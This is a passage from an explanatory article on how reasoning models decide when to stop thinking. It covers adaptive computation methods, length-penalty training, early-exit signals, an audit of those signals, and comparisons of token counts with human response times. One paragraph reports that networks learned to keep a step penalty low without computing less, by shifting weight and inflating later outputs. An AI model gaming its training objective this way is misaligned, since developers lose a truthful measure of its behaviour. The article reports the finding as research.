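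Suppose the halting unit produces 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, so the network stops after the fourth step. It then averages its answers from all four steps, using the halting numbers as weights. Because the weights must add up to 1, the last step gets the remaining 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Without a charge for steps, the network would tend to continue for as long as it could. Graves therefore added one to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

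training loss = prediction error + τ × (number of steps + weight of the last step)

In the example, the charge is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2, and τ sets how much it matters compared with errors. A charge based only on the number of steps would not work, because training adjusts a network by tiny amounts, and a tiny change in the halting numbers usually leaves the number of steps at four but does change the leftover weight. If the third number rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the charge falls to 4.1. If it rises to 0.6, the total reaches 1 after three steps, and the charge falls to 3 + 0.6 = 3.6.

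Graves tested the method on lists of 64 numbers, each 1, −1 or 0. The network had to determine whether the list contained an odd number of 1s. Without the method, a simple network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With it, the average error was below 5% when τ was 0.03 or less. The method didn't improve text prediction much, but the network took more steps where the next character was hard to predict, such as at the ends of sentences.

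The results depended heavily on τ, and Graves found no obvious way to choose it. Ben had the same problem at the junction, where the best stopping rule depended on how much he lost by asking each question.

Networks can also learn to keep a penalty low without computing less. When the penalty was based on the average number of steps implied by the halting numbers, networks learned to put nearly all the weight on the first step, which kept the average low. They then ran for more steps and made the last outputs so large that these dominated the final answer despite their tiny weight.

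### A distribution over stopping points

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) removed the averaging. After each step, the network estimates the probability of stopping now, given that it has not stopped already. A reasoning model assigns the same kind of probability to its end-of-thinking marker. If the four numbers in the example were these probabilities, the network would have a 10% chance of stopping at the first step, 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% at the second, 25% at the third and 19% at the fourth, with a 19% chance of continuing further. The network stops at random according to these probabilities and gives the answer it has at that step.

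In training, the error at each step counts in proportion to the chance of stopping there. Banino and colleagues added a penalty for departing from a preset distribution of stopping times, rather than for each step taken. The number that sets this distribution is easier to interpret than τ. A value of 0.1, for example, corresponds to an average of about ten steps. On the odd-or-even task, a network trained with this value learned to take only about three. The method failed at 0.9, which implies about one step.

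The network could also handle harder problems than it had trained on. After training on lists of up to 48 numbers, it was almost always right on lists of 49 to 96, where Graves's method did no better than guessing. It took about five steps on these longer lists, nearly twice as many as on the shorter ones. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, it used 1,658 steps, while a similar network with Graves's method used 10,161.

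*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that on binary addition, this kind of training often led to nearly all the probability being placed on a single stopping point. Training the stopping probabilities by reinforcement learning instead gave higher accuracy and more consistent results.

### Loops inside a language model

Most language models pass each token through a stack of layers once. An early-exit network can stop partway through the stack if its prediction is already clear. A recurrent-depth or looped network passes each token through the same layers several times and can stop after any loop. Both save computation within each token, so they don't shorten the written reasoning.

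*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a pair of models that use up to four loops per token. After each loop, a small component called a gate estimates the probability of stopping, as in PonderNet. The model stops once the accumulated probability passes a threshold that the user can set.

Without a correction, training tends to push such a gate towards always using the last loop. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so training shifts probability towards them. Those loops then count for more in training, which improves them further. The researchers counteracted this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability across the loops.

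They then froze the rest of the model and trained only the gate. Its target depended on how much the latest loop had reduced the prediction error:

target probability of continuing = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (improvement − 0.005)))

The gate therefore learns to continue while the loops help and to stop when progress stalls, much like Metcalfe and Kornell's rule for studying. Like any rule that judges one step at a time, it can stop too early. The formula also favors continuing. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 99%, but no improvement still gives 44%, so a useless loop trains the gate only weakly to stop.

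*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested whether learned gates are better than simple confidence rules. A gate usually does two things: it determines when the model stops, and it sets how much each loop's error counts in training. The researchers separated these functions in small models that did arithmetic with up to six loops. They fixed in advance how much each loop's error counted, trained the model, and only then added a rule that stopped it when its confidence was high enough. This model reached 95% accuracy with 1.4 loops on average and 98% with 1.5. A comparable model with a learned gate needed 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%.

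To find out why, they froze both models and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on the first model but did not improve the second, so the main problem was what the loops had learned rather than the gate.

The results for Ouro itself were more even. In 12 combinations of model and test, a simple rule was more accurate than Ouro's gate in five and used fewer loops in seven. On a set of easy science questions, the gate reduced the average from 4 loops to 2.5 and made the smaller model 1.6 times as fast, while accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.4%. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) also found that on school mathematics, choosing the number of loops for each token gave higher accuracy than using a fixed number with the same average.

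### Training a model to follow a length limit

Developers can also train a model to change the length of its written reasoning. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem and scored attempts as follows:

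score = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens written|

If the model writes 1,500 tokens when asked for 1,000, a right answer scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0. A right answer therefore scores higher than any wrong one unless its length is off by more than 3,333 tokens.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the request as an upper limit. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores:

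score = 0.5 + α × (limit − tokens written), kept between 0 and 1

With α at 0.0003 again, a right answer receives a reward of 0.65 if it is 500 tokens under the limit and 0.35 if it is 500 over. Finishing early increases the reward only if the answer is right.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a small model on mathematics problems, each with a requested length of 100 to 4,000 tokens. On mathematics tests, the average length was within about 3% of the request, but individual traces were typically off by 18%. On other kinds of questions, the average was off by 20% to 40%. The version trained to match the requested length exactly was about one percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length control. L1-Max, which treats the request as an upper limit, was as accurate as the model without length control and often used far fewer tokens than the exact version.

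The training also improved short reasoning. With about 720 tokens per problem, L1-Max solved 46.2% of problems across four math tests, while the non-reasoning model it was derived from solved 41.0% at a similar length.

However, the exact version does not learn when to stop. If the user asks for 3,000 tokens and the model has the right answer after 800, the scoring rule penalizes it for stopping there. The user decides how many tokens the model should use, but may not know how hard the problem is. L1-Max leaves more of the decision to the model.

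### Learning from its own short traces

Huang and colleagues, whose search found traces that were both shorter and more accurate, then used such traces in training. Their method, SAGE, runs the same kind of search over whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. During training, the model writes four possible next steps for each of two partial traces, and SAGE keeps the two of the eight resulting traces in which the model is most confident.

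In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each problem. Huang and colleagues replaced two of these with traces from SAGE. They changed nothing else and added no reward for brevity. SAGE's traces were short, but training made traces like them more likely because they were more often right.

The results on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, allow a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning and with ThinkPrune, a method that gradually tightens a token limit during training:

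| Model | Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | None added | 20.9% | 11,669 |
| | ThinkPrune | 19.7% | 6,918 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 24.1% | 8,263 |
| | With SAGE | 26.5% | 7,479 |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.6% | 13,981 |
| | With SAGE | 66.6% | 10,052 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning also shortened the traces, so SAGE accounts for only part of the reduction. The contest has 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two in accuracy means little. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, SAGE cut Qwen3-8B's average from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, and accuracy went from 94.4% to 95.0%. Ordinary training cut the average to 4,470 tokens. Training the 1.5B model took 30 hours with SAGE and 27 without it.

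A model can be confident in a tempting wrong answer, as Ana was, and SAGE's search might then favour that answer. In training, the scoring program catches the error by comparing the model's answer with the right one.

### Learning confidence instead of brevity

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues shortened a model's reasoning without rewarding short traces or right answers (*Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, 2026). They cut the model's own traces just before the word "Wait" and prompted it for an answer at each cut. They calculated its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

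They then trained the model to predict this percentage at each cut. Afterwards, they let it reason as usual, without asking about its confidence or interrupting it. Its traces became shorter anyway. These are averages over five tests in mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | −11.1% |
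| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | −10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | −19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% | 70.8% | −11.1% |

The reductions in length were statistically significant, but the changes in accuracy were not. The training used only 600 problems, all from mathematics contests, but the reductions extended to science and programming.

When the researchers shuffled the percentages among the training examples, the traces did not get shorter, so the model must have learned something from the percentages themselves. Surprisingly, telling the model whether each answer was right worked less well, making Gemma's traces 6% longer and Nemotron's only 3% shorter. One possible reason is that a model can learn to read its confidence from its internal state but often cannot tell whether it is right.

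In Nelson and Narens's terms, the researchers trained monitoring, and control changed too. Before the training, Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after first reaching 95% confidence, so it was not using this signal well. The experiments don't show how predicting confidence leads a model to stop sooner. If the model is overconfident, this training could also lead it to stop at wrong answers.

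### Effort settings and deadlines

Some developers let users choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high effort settings, with medium as the default, and none sets a target length. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a numerical setting instead. The developers trained the model with L1's two scoring rules and instructions to think for at most a given number of tokens, from 1,024 to 16,384.

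Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested how such controls work under a deadline. They ran two GPT-OSS models on the same multiple-choice questions at different effort settings. They cut each high-effort trace to the length of the finished low- or medium-effort trace and compared the answers. The lower settings were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points.

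The lower-effort traces were complete while most of the high-effort ones were still in progress, so this doesn't mean that low effort produces better reasoning. When Carlon and colleagues stopped every trace at 512 tokens, most of the difference came from questions where only the lower-effort trace had finished. They found no clear difference where both were unfinished. High effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish, so the best setting depends on the deadline.

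Finishing early also led to extreme confidence in some wrong answers. The right option had a probability of less than one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of cases after completed lower-effort reasoning, compared with 0.2% to 12% after interrupted high-effort reasoning.

Because Qwen3-14B had no comparable effort settings in their study, Carlon and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt and asked for concise reasoning. Its traces became 12% to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. On graduate-level science questions, raising the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace length only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Only 2% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit.

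Asking the model to be concise and give a usable answer early worked better. On a broader set of questions, this raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5% when the researchers stopped the model at 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

### Do length penalties make models give up on hard problems?

The simplest length penalty, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, gives a right answer a score of 1 − γ × tokens and a wrong answer 0. Suppose a model can stop after 2,000 or 8,000 tokens on a hard problem:

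| | Stop at 2,000 tokens | Stop at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 20% | 50% |
| Expected score if γ = 0.00005 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Expected score if γ = 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

With the smaller penalty, the model does best to keep thinking. Doubling the penalty makes it better to stop at 2,000 tokens, even though stopping there lowers its chance of being right from 50% to 20%. On an easy problem that needs only 2,000 tokens, both penalties correctly make it best to stop there.

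The way training compares attempts adds to the risk. Many methods score several attempts at the same problem and favour those that did better than the rest. If all the attempts are right, their scores differ only because of length, so the model learns only to be brief. It learns nothing if all the attempts are wrong, because they all score 0. The pressure to be brief therefore comes mostly from problems that the model already solves, and the model may carry this habit over to harder ones.

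Length penalties can also make training fail. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that accuracy can collapse suddenly as answers get shorter, often early in training. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, explains that length is a poor signal because a short trace may mean either that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input.

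But the evidence that hard problems suffer most is weaker than this reasoning suggests. Huang and colleagues compared four other methods of training a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason more briefly. The largest losses were on the easiest set, MATH-500, where the original model got 92% right and the methods lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 4.3 points. On AIME 2025, where the original got 37% right, they lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points, and on AIME 2024 accuracy hardly fell. The contests have few problems, though, and further training may have improved the model on hard problems enough to hide some of the harm.

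Most remedies make the length penalty depend on difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty for right answers on problems the model rarely solves. In the simplest version, if the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, the right answer gets an eighth of the usual penalty. Traces that reach the maximum length still get the full penalty, so the model can't gain by using up all its tokens. The survey also describes GRPO-λ, which penalizes length only on problems the model already answers well.

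Some problems are beyond the model, so a low success rate doesn't always mean that more thinking would help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) therefore estimates from the model's own attempts whether a longer or shorter trace would help on each problem and adjusts length only if the attempts show a clear gap in accuracy.

Other methods target particular parts of a trace. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the penalty among the steps according to how much progress each makes. *Know When to Stop* (2026) penalizes segments in which the model's answer drifts, because a penalty on every token also discourages reasoning that hard problems need.

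Methods that adjust the penalty by success rate need repeated attempts and known answers, which are available only in training. On a new question, the model has to estimate the difficulty itself, and it may still stop too soon on one that only looks easy, such as the bat-and-ball problem.

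## Can reasoning be cut short without losing accuracy?

Software can often cut a reasoning trace short without changing the answer, but no current method does so reliably. In the broadest test so far, methods that saved many tokens usually lowered accuracy, and the method that best preserved accuracy saved few tokens. A rule tuned to one kind of problem can do better. On mathematics, one such rule saved a quarter to a half of the tokens and lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points.

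### A loop around the model

Early stopping leaves the model unchanged. A separate program checks a signal repeatedly, for example every 128 tokens or each time the model writes "Wait". If the signal meets the criterion, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker. Otherwise, the model continues until the next check.

Many signals come from trial answers. The program forces an answer from a copy of the trace so far, then discards the copy if the model should keep thinking. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example in which Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? Each of the 18 shares is 162/18 = 9 years, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. The model Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its trial answers along the way were:

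| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping at 512 tokens would have saved half of the reasoning. Stopping at 128 would have produced Allen's present age.

### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether these numbers can be used to predict if an answer is correct. They split the model's reasoning wherever it changed course with words like "alternatively", and had another model mark the answer in each piece as right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of the piece.

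The probe outputs a probability that the current answer is correct, and reasoning stops when that probability passes a threshold. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, a threshold of 85% saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 90% saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

The threshold may not suit other problems. The probe's probabilities were off by an average of 3 percentage points on the kind of mathematics it was trained on, but by 28 on harder contest problems. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 84% of the time on the familiar kind and 76% of the time on the contest problems. Its resolution therefore worsened less than its calibration, so a developer could partly correct the problem by choosing a new threshold.

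Another internal signal is entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 if one token has probability 1, 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 0.5, and 2.30 if ten tokens each have probability 0.1.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, insert a temporary end-of-thinking marker after each paragraph and measure the entropy of the single token that would follow. It usually falls as the model works towards an answer and then levels off. To detect this, they keep a running mean M and a running variance V:

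new M = 0.8 × old M + 0.2 × entropy

new V = 0.8 × old V + 0.2 × (entropy − new M)²

Reasoning stops when V, corrected for starting at zero, falls below a threshold. Each check takes about as much computation as one extra token. Wang and colleagues report savings of 12% to 22% on two sets of math problems with no loss of accuracy.

Their method stops the reasoning when the entropy is steady, even if it is still high because the model remains uncertain. Metcalfe and Kornell's rule similarly lets students drop a word they are no longer learning. The entropy can also come from a different model reading the same text. Wang and colleagues used a small local model to decide when Claude 3.7 should stop, which works only if the small model can read Claude's reasoning.

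### Signals from trial answers

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEER, the best-known method that uses trial answers. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", DEER replaces it with a request for the final answer, then averages the probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the reply. Suppose the reply is "109", in three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92. The average is 0.96, so with a threshold of 0.95 the model stops reasoning. If the average is below the threshold, DEER puts the "Wait" back and the model continues.

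In this first version, DEER shortened the traces of four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models by 31% to 43% and raised their accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. A later version, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026), covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reports traces 19% to 80% shorter.

Confidence can be misleading in DEER, just as it was for Ana on the bat-and-ball problem. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 models were overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER's developers also required the model to generate the end-of-thinking marker unprompted after giving a trial answer. When Xiang and colleagues tried each condition alone, requiring the marker gave higher accuracy than requiring high confidence.

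Checking whether successive trial answers agree doesn't require probabilities. In the problem about Allen's age, a rule that stops after two matching answers would stop at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99. A rule that requires three would stop at 1,024 tokens and save fewer than ten tokens after subtracting those used for its seven trial answers.

The same trade-off appears in tests of Answer Convergence, which stops the reasoning when successive answers agree. When Min and colleagues ran it on a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, it cut token use by 82% but lowered average accuracy from 58.0% to 35.1%. Nguyen and colleagues required ten matching answers in a row, and a similar model's accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 72.1% on a different set of problems.

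Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, first uses a small language model to check whether each step of reasoning mostly repeats the one before. If it does, PUMA prompts for trial answers and stops the reasoning only if they have high confidence and agree with each other. Min and colleagues report an average saving of 26.2% with accuracy preserved.

### Asking whether the model has thought enough

A program can also ask the model whether its reasoning is sufficient to answer the question. In Xiang and colleagues' method, DTSR, the model gives a score from 0 to 100, and reasoning stops only at 100. The checkpoints are again words like "Wait", at least 64 tokens apart. With DTSR, Qwen3 models wrote 29% to 35% fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

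The result depends partly on how the program asks for the score. DTSR puts the question and the trace into a fresh prompt, so the model judges the reasoning as though someone else had written it. Xiang and colleagues also tested a variant, DTSR-1, that asks for the score in the middle of the trace. On one set of mathematics problems, DTSR-1 used 3,254 tokens on average and reached 94.2% accuracy, while DTSR used 2,247 and reached 95.0%.

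### Ten methods on the same traces

These savings come from studies with different models, problems and ways of counting tokens. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-stopping methods on five open models and eight benchmarks. Each model reasoned through each question once, and the researchers replayed the trace to see where each method would have stopped the reasoning. They counted every generated token, including those used for trial answers and other checks.

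The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with one method for each kind of signal. Thought Calibration uses a probe on hidden states, and EntroCut uses entropy.

| | Mathematics and science | Coding | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1% | 45.8% | 60.2% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 52.8% | 59.4% |
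| EntroCut | 77.3% | 47.8% | 59.5% |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1% | Not compared | 60.9% |
| DTSR-1 | 70.4% | 46.4% | 60.0% |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |

On mathematics and science, every method in the table lowered accuracy by at least five points. Another method, Statistical Early Exit, kept accuracy at 82.4% but generally saved few tokens. A vote between DEER and EntroCut didn't solve the problem either, reaching 78.2% accuracy.

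Nguyen and colleagues also scored efficiency on a scale where 1 means matching the oracle's token use at every level of accuracy. DEER scored 0.38 with gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science. The highest score for any combination of method, model and subject was 0.47.

### Why the oracle flatters what is possible

The oracle in the table cannot be used in practice, because it requires having the right answer in advance. For each question, Nguyen and colleagues cut the trace at 12 lengths, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and the oracle selects the shortest one that gives the right answer.

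The oracle also counts lucky guesses as successes. Suppose a model guesses at random on a four-option question, independently at each of the 12 lengths. It has a 25% chance of being right at any one length, but a 97% chance (1 − 0.75¹²) of being right at least once, which the oracle counts as a success. Real trial answers are less independent, so the actual effect is smaller.

The results fit this explanation, because the oracle's lead over full reasoning was largest on the factual tests, where every question was multiple-choice or had two possible answers. One model, R1-Qwen3-8B, scored 54.0% on these tests with full reasoning and 73.0% with the oracle. Zhou and colleagues used the probability of a right answer instead of single lucky answers, and estimated that perfect stopping would add only about two percentage points on mathematics. However, the oracle may overstate how much reasoning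 ideal stopping needs, because it can't stop between its 12 lengths.

### Coding and factual questions

Trial answers are a poor signal for code. The first 20 tokens of a program are often just imports and a function's name, which a model can predict with high confidence before it has worked out how to solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed trial answers of 100 tokens for coding. They excluded methods that need a complete trial answer from the comparison, because the model would have to write a whole program at every checkpoint. DEER did slightly better than full reasoning with gpt-oss-20b, but for four of the five models, no method reached 0.15 on the efficiency scale.

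On factual questions, some methods of cutting reasoning short were less accurate than no reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B was right 52.4% of the time when it answered immediately and 56.9% after full reasoning. It was right only 46.5% of the time with DEER and 45.9% with EntroCut, although both used more tokens than an immediate answer. Apparently, a half-finished trace can make a model less accurate than having no trace. This didn't happen with every model, as DEER raised R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.5%.

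### Does watching the model beat a fixed limit?

A developer could also ignore all these signals and stop every trace after the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues compared this with more sophisticated rules on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. They tuned each rule on practice questions so that, with high confidence, stopping early would turn a right answer into a wrong one on at most 5% of questions.

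The fixed limit saved 20.5% of the tokens on average, and it saved more than answer agreement did in 14 of the 15 cases. A signal that is sometimes wrong needs a very strict criterion to keep losses below 5%, and traces often meet that criterion too late to save many tokens.

Dong and colleagues' own rule combines eight measurements, including confidence, agreement and how often words like "wait" appear. It saved 22.7% of tokens on average, hardly more than the fixed limit. With Qwen3 models on mathematics, though, it saved 25% to 51%, which was 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed limit. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, it saved 4 to 14 points less.

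The rules also need retuning for new tasks. When Dong and colleagues tuned a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, stopping early lost the correct answer on more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairings.

### What the checks cost

A trial answer is short, but the model has to process the question and the trace before it can give one. This takes little extra computation if the software keeps the earlier calculations in memory. In Dong and colleagues' tests, trial answers at every checkpoint added between 0.8% and 7.2% to the reasoning tokens.

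Without that memory, the checks can use up all the savings. Suppose the question about Allen's age takes 50 tokens, and each token the program sends again costs a quarter as much as a generated one. A rule that checks at the first six points in the table and stops at 768 tokens generates 796 tokens, including the trial answers. It also sends the question and the growing trace once for each check and once more each time the model resumes, which comes to 3,878 tokens. The total is:

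796 + 0.25 × 3,878 ≈ 1,766

Full reasoning uses 1,065 tokens, and the rule that stops early uses 66% more. Reasoning with a fixed limit of 512 tokens, plus one trial answer, uses about 658 tokens in total.

Frequent checks can be wasteful even with good software. When Min and colleagues tested DEER and counted every generated token, it saved 22% overall with two models. With a third, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, it used 31% more tokens than full reasoning overall, and about four times as many on graduate-level science questions.

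Reasoning that uses fewer tokens can still take longer. Xiang and colleagues found that DEER cut the average length on one set of mathematics problems from 4,480 tokens to 2,601 but raised the time from 3.1 seconds to 4.2. Part of this delay came from software that made finished problems wait for others in the same batch.

### When a right answer doesn't last

Most early-stopping rules assume that once a model can give the right answer, it will still be able to later. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by taking each right answer obtained by one method and checking the answers other methods obtained later in the same trace. The share of these later answers that were wrong ranged from 0.8% for gpt-oss-20b on a 2026 mathematics contest to 20.6% for R1-Qwen3-8B on a test of whether statements are factual.

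Part of this is chance, because a model that samples its answers can give different ones from the same trace. To separate chance from real drops in accuracy, the researchers stopped traces at random points and sampled eight answers at each. Accuracy usually rose with more reasoning. The drops between earlier and later points exceeded what chance would produce by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

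The methods failed more often by stopping too soon than by missing a correct answer that was later lost. But the reversals make agreement a less reliable signal. In a close reading of 56 reversals, 23 happened while the candidate answer written in the trace stayed the same.

### Reasoning after the marker

Inserting the end-of-thinking marker doesn't always stop a model from thinking. Nguyen and colleagues found words like "wait" and "hmm" in the final answers after nearly half of the earliest stops with Qwen3.5-4B, but almost never with gpt-oss-20b.

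Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied cases in which a model carried on after the inserted marker and later generated a second one. With DEER, this happened on 34% of problems for QwQ-32B and 16% for a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, but on less than 3% for two other models. In the 14B model's mathematics traces, the second marker never appeared when the model had ended its reasoning by itself, but it appeared about 40% of the time when DEER had removed over 90% of the trace.

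Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were giving the inserted marker too little attention, which is the weight a model places on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They increased this weight. On the 99 problems where the 14B model had previously kept reasoning after the marker, its average answer shrank from 1,678 tokens to 777, but its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. The extra reasoning had therefore probably been useful, and some of DEER's accuracy may come from reasoning it failed to stop. Accuracy rose slightly on the other 401 problems, so overall accuracy barely changed.

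Even when a model stops cleanly, its shortened reasoning may not justify the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had another model rate, from 10 to 100, how well the reasoning supported the answer. Among correct answers, shortened reasoning had a lower average rating than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b averaged 85 with full reasoning and 66 with DEER. This could be a problem for users who want to check the reasoning, but less so for those who only need the answer. The ratings don't measure whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

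### Why the original papers looked better

The methods' developers generally reported that accuracy stayed the same or rose. In Nguyen and colleagues' audit, it fell with all five models on mathematics and science:

| Method | Tokens saved, developers' tests | Change in accuracy, developers' tests | Change in accuracy, audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | 19% to 80% | +0.3 to +5.0 points | −3.1 to −11.6 points |
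| PUMA | 26% on average | +0.4 to +2.2 points on three models | −2.5 to −15.1 points |
| DTSR (DTSR-1 in the audit) | 29% to 35% | −0.9 to +0.4 points | −1.8 to −28.2 points |

One reason is that a method looks better when full reasoning does badly. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 tests, the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 26.7% of the problems in a 2024 contest with full reasoning and 33.3% with DEER. When Min and colleagues ran the same model on the same contest, it solved 50.0% with full reasoning and 40.0% with DEER. A tighter limit on length could explain Yang's result, since stopping early helps a model that would otherwise run out of tokens before answering. Chance may also have contributed, because the contest has few problems.

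The audit's choices explain part of the gap. It tested DTSR-1 instead of DTSR because DTSR's fresh prompt prevents the software from reusing earlier calculations, but Xiang and colleagues had already found DTSR-1 weaker. The audit also used looser stopping criteria, which stop more traces too soon. It let DTSR-1 stop at a score of 80 instead of 100, and set PUMA's confidence threshold at 0.90 instead of the 0.98 that Min and colleagues had used.

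The audit also limited final answers to 2,048 tokens, so a model that kept reasoning after the marker might have reached the limit before answering. In Koh and colleagues' tests, answers with this continued reasoning averaged 5,668 tokens on some contest problems.

So the audit is stronger evidence against using these methods with the same settings everywhere than against tuning them to a particular model and task.

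### Would larger models stop more reliably?

The audit can't settle this because it tested only five models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, and all of them are open, unlike most leading models, whose full reasoning isn't visible. It also ran most benchmarks only once and counted tokens instead of measuring time or energy.

The other studies give mixed hints about larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes generally worked better on larger models, so the signals may improve with size. But in Koh and colleagues' tests, the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 ignored the inserted marker far more often than the 1.5B version did. A 14B Qwen3 model rarely ignored it, so size wasn't the only factor. Cutting reasoning short may also save less in leading models if their developers have already trained them to stop sooner.

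## Do models spend their thinking as people do?

Reasoning models tend to write longer traces on problems that take people longer, but they seem to behave differently from people when an attempt is failing. On one set of visual puzzles, people's failed attempts were shorter than their successful ones, while models' failed attempts were longer. People may give up when they stop making progress while models keep going, but other explanations also fit the data.

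### Seconds and tokens

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared people and reasoning models on the same problems from seven tasks. The researchers measured people's response times in milliseconds and the length of the models' reasoning traces in tokens. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they didn't time the models because a model's speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. ARC, in which the solver works out a transformation from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most of both.

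*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with human response times. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, so trace length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but this is less impressive than the within-task result. It is based on only seven averages, and the gap between simple sums and grid puzzles is so large that almost any sensible measure of effort would reflect it.

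Models' token counts also track human decision time on questions with no agreed right answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a content policy. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 judged the same pairs, nearly 30,000 in all. When a model's token count was one standard deviation higher, people took about one second longer to decide. Their median decision time was 11.2 seconds.

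That effect is small, but Davidson also had a more direct test. He paired the posts at random, so in some pairs both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, and people and models had to look for other differences. People took 4.5 seconds longer on these pairs, and each model used over one standard deviation more tokens. Because the pairing was random, the similarity itself must have caused the extra effort in both people and models.

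### Three objections

In 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published de Varda and colleagues' study, printed three letters criticizing it. The researchers replied to each.

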